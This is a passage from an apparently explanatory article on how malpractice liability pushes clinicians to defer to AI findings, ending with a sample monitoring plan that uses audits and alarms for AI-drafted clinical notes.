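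The threat of a lawsuit may influence clinicians more than an appraisal does. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so if a cancer is found two years later, anyone who reopens the scan can see the mark the radiologist dismissed.

Such a mark could strengthen hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and even jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the radiologist who missed it.

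Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects judgements of radiologists' culpability with more than 1,300 participants. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), people considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that this could leave a radiologist worse off than if they had missed the same abnormality without AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if they had agreed with the AI, and that learning the AI's error rates also made jurors more lenient.

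These results suggest that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. If a radiologist accepts a wrong all-clear, the AI's agreement is a partial defence, but if they dismiss a correct warning, there is a record that the AI was right. Yet oversight exists partly to catch wrong all-clears. When radiologists think a warning is false, it may be safest for them to accept it or order another scan. The override rate then falls, and some patients have tests they don't need.

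*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, tested whether the way a radiologist works affects how mock jurors assign fault. In the scenario, the AI had flagged a brain scan as abnormal, and the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after one review of the scan, and 53% after two. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. The radiologist failed to report the bleed in both versions, so jurors gave credit for the recorded second review. That could encourage radiologists to take a real second look, but they could also get the credit by opening the scan twice.

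The pull towards agreement isn't limited to American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had suffered harm from a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision:

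| AI advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups gave statistically equivalent ratings to doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it. When it recommended a standard dose, doctors who rejected the advice were rated less than one point lower than those who accepted it, and still above the midpoint of the scale. Rejecting a standard dose also departs from usual practice, so the lower ratings may not be due to disagreement with the AI alone. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

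All of these experiments used hypothetical cases, and none shows how a real court would rule after hearing experts on both sides. But clinicians may change their behaviour because of what they fear a court will do.

### Individual accountability or learning

One argument for holding individual clinicians accountable is that patients have been told a doctor checks the AI's work. If a doctor signs hundreds of notes without reading them, that assurance is false, and better software or training may not change this. Another argument is that colleagues who do read their notes work longer hours for the same pay. Airports already send screeners with low scores for extra training, and even with that consequence, the scores predicted how well screeners found real prohibited items.

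The case against judging clinicians by these measures is that the data are too weak and that using them this way makes them weaker. Individual scores are usually too imprecise, for the reasons given in the discussion of re-review. Clinicians who expect punishment may also stop reporting errors they nearly missed, and the hospital needs those reports to learn where the tool fails. Poor oversight may also result from the employer's own policies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the factors that undermine oversight. It would be unfair for an employer to set such a target and then discipline the doctors who met it.

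The disagreement is largely about what counts as evidence. A low edit rate or a short review time is a reason to look at a doctor's notes but is too ambiguous to justify a penalty. Several signed notes with serious errors that the doctor had time to correct are much better evidence, because a reviewer can examine each one and the doctor can respond to the findings. Hospitals can therefore use these surrogate measures for learning and still act on proven neglect.

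A hospital can promise to use data only for learning and keep clinicians' names out of its audit results, but it can't guarantee that a court will never see the underlying log. It should tell staff this before monitoring starts.

### A monitoring plan for a note-drafting tool

Suppose 30 family doctors sign 6,000 AI-drafted notes a month, or about ten per doctor each working day. The department first checks whether the doctors have time to review the notes. *For the record* cites simulation research in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, each doctor would need about 45 minutes a day. If the timetable allows only 15 minutes, the department should change the timetable or limit the tool before it monitors anyone.

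For the first three months, it records normal values without setting off alarms. After that, software checks three figures each month. The baseline below for unedited notes comes from UC Davis, and the other baselines are invented. "Critical edits" are changes to drug names, doses and negations. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend detecting these alongside any measure of how much the text changed.

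| Alarm | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited notes rise from 15% to 21% | Doctors have stopped reading drafts | Drafts now suit the doctors' style | Software updates, then a sample of unedited notes |
| Notes signed faster than anyone could read them rise from 2% to 6% | Doctors are signing unread notes | Doctors read the text during the visit | When the text first appeared on screen |
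| Critical edits fall from 30 to 15 per 1,000 notes | Doctors are missing errors | The tool makes fewer errors | The error rate in randomly sampled drafts |
| Critical edits rise from 30 to 60 per 1,000 notes | The tool has become worse | Doctors have become more careful | The types of error and the software version |

The alarm limits should reflect how much each figure varied from month to month during the baseline period. Holidays or a new group of trainees may set off an alarm every year.

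Reviewers check these figures against a random sample of 100 notes a month. They compare each AI draft with the recording, list its serious errors and see whether the signed version still contains them. They don't know which notes set off an alarm or who signed them. At UC Davis's rate of 5.3%, a year's sample would include about 64 drafts with serious errors, enough to estimate d within about 10 points. At 20 minutes a note, the reviews take 400 hours a year.

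The department can't wait a year to act, so it also counts the serious errors that remain in signed notes each quarter. In a sample of 300 notes, about 16 drafts would contain one. The chance of finding eight or more in the signed notes is about 2% if doctors catch 80% of them, which leaves about three, and about 73% if doctors catch 40%. It is reasonable to suspend the tool at eight while the department investigates. The count could still stay below eight in a quarter when doctors miss many errors, which is one reason to keep the monthly alarms.

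Suppose that after an update in month seven, unedited notes rise to 21% and critical edits fall by half. Better drafts could explain both changes, so reviewers check 200 unedited notes from before the update and 200 from after it. They find serious errors in four of the earlier notes and 13 of the later ones. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so better drafts are an unlikely explanation. If the random sample shows about the same error rate in all drafts as before, doctors are probably missing more errors. If that rate has risen, worse drafts are at least part of the cause.

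The department then looks at what changed for the doctors. The update may have hidden the transcript behind an extra click, or managers may have shortened appointments because the tool was supposed to save time. The clinical lead unmasks a doctor's name and discusses the reviewed notes with that doctor only if those notes repeatedly point to the same person.

Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend treating the withdrawal of a tool as a normal safety function and deciding in advance who has the authority to suspend it. Here the clinical lead could suspend the tool on the day the count reaches eight, and the doctors would write their own notes until the department found the cause.
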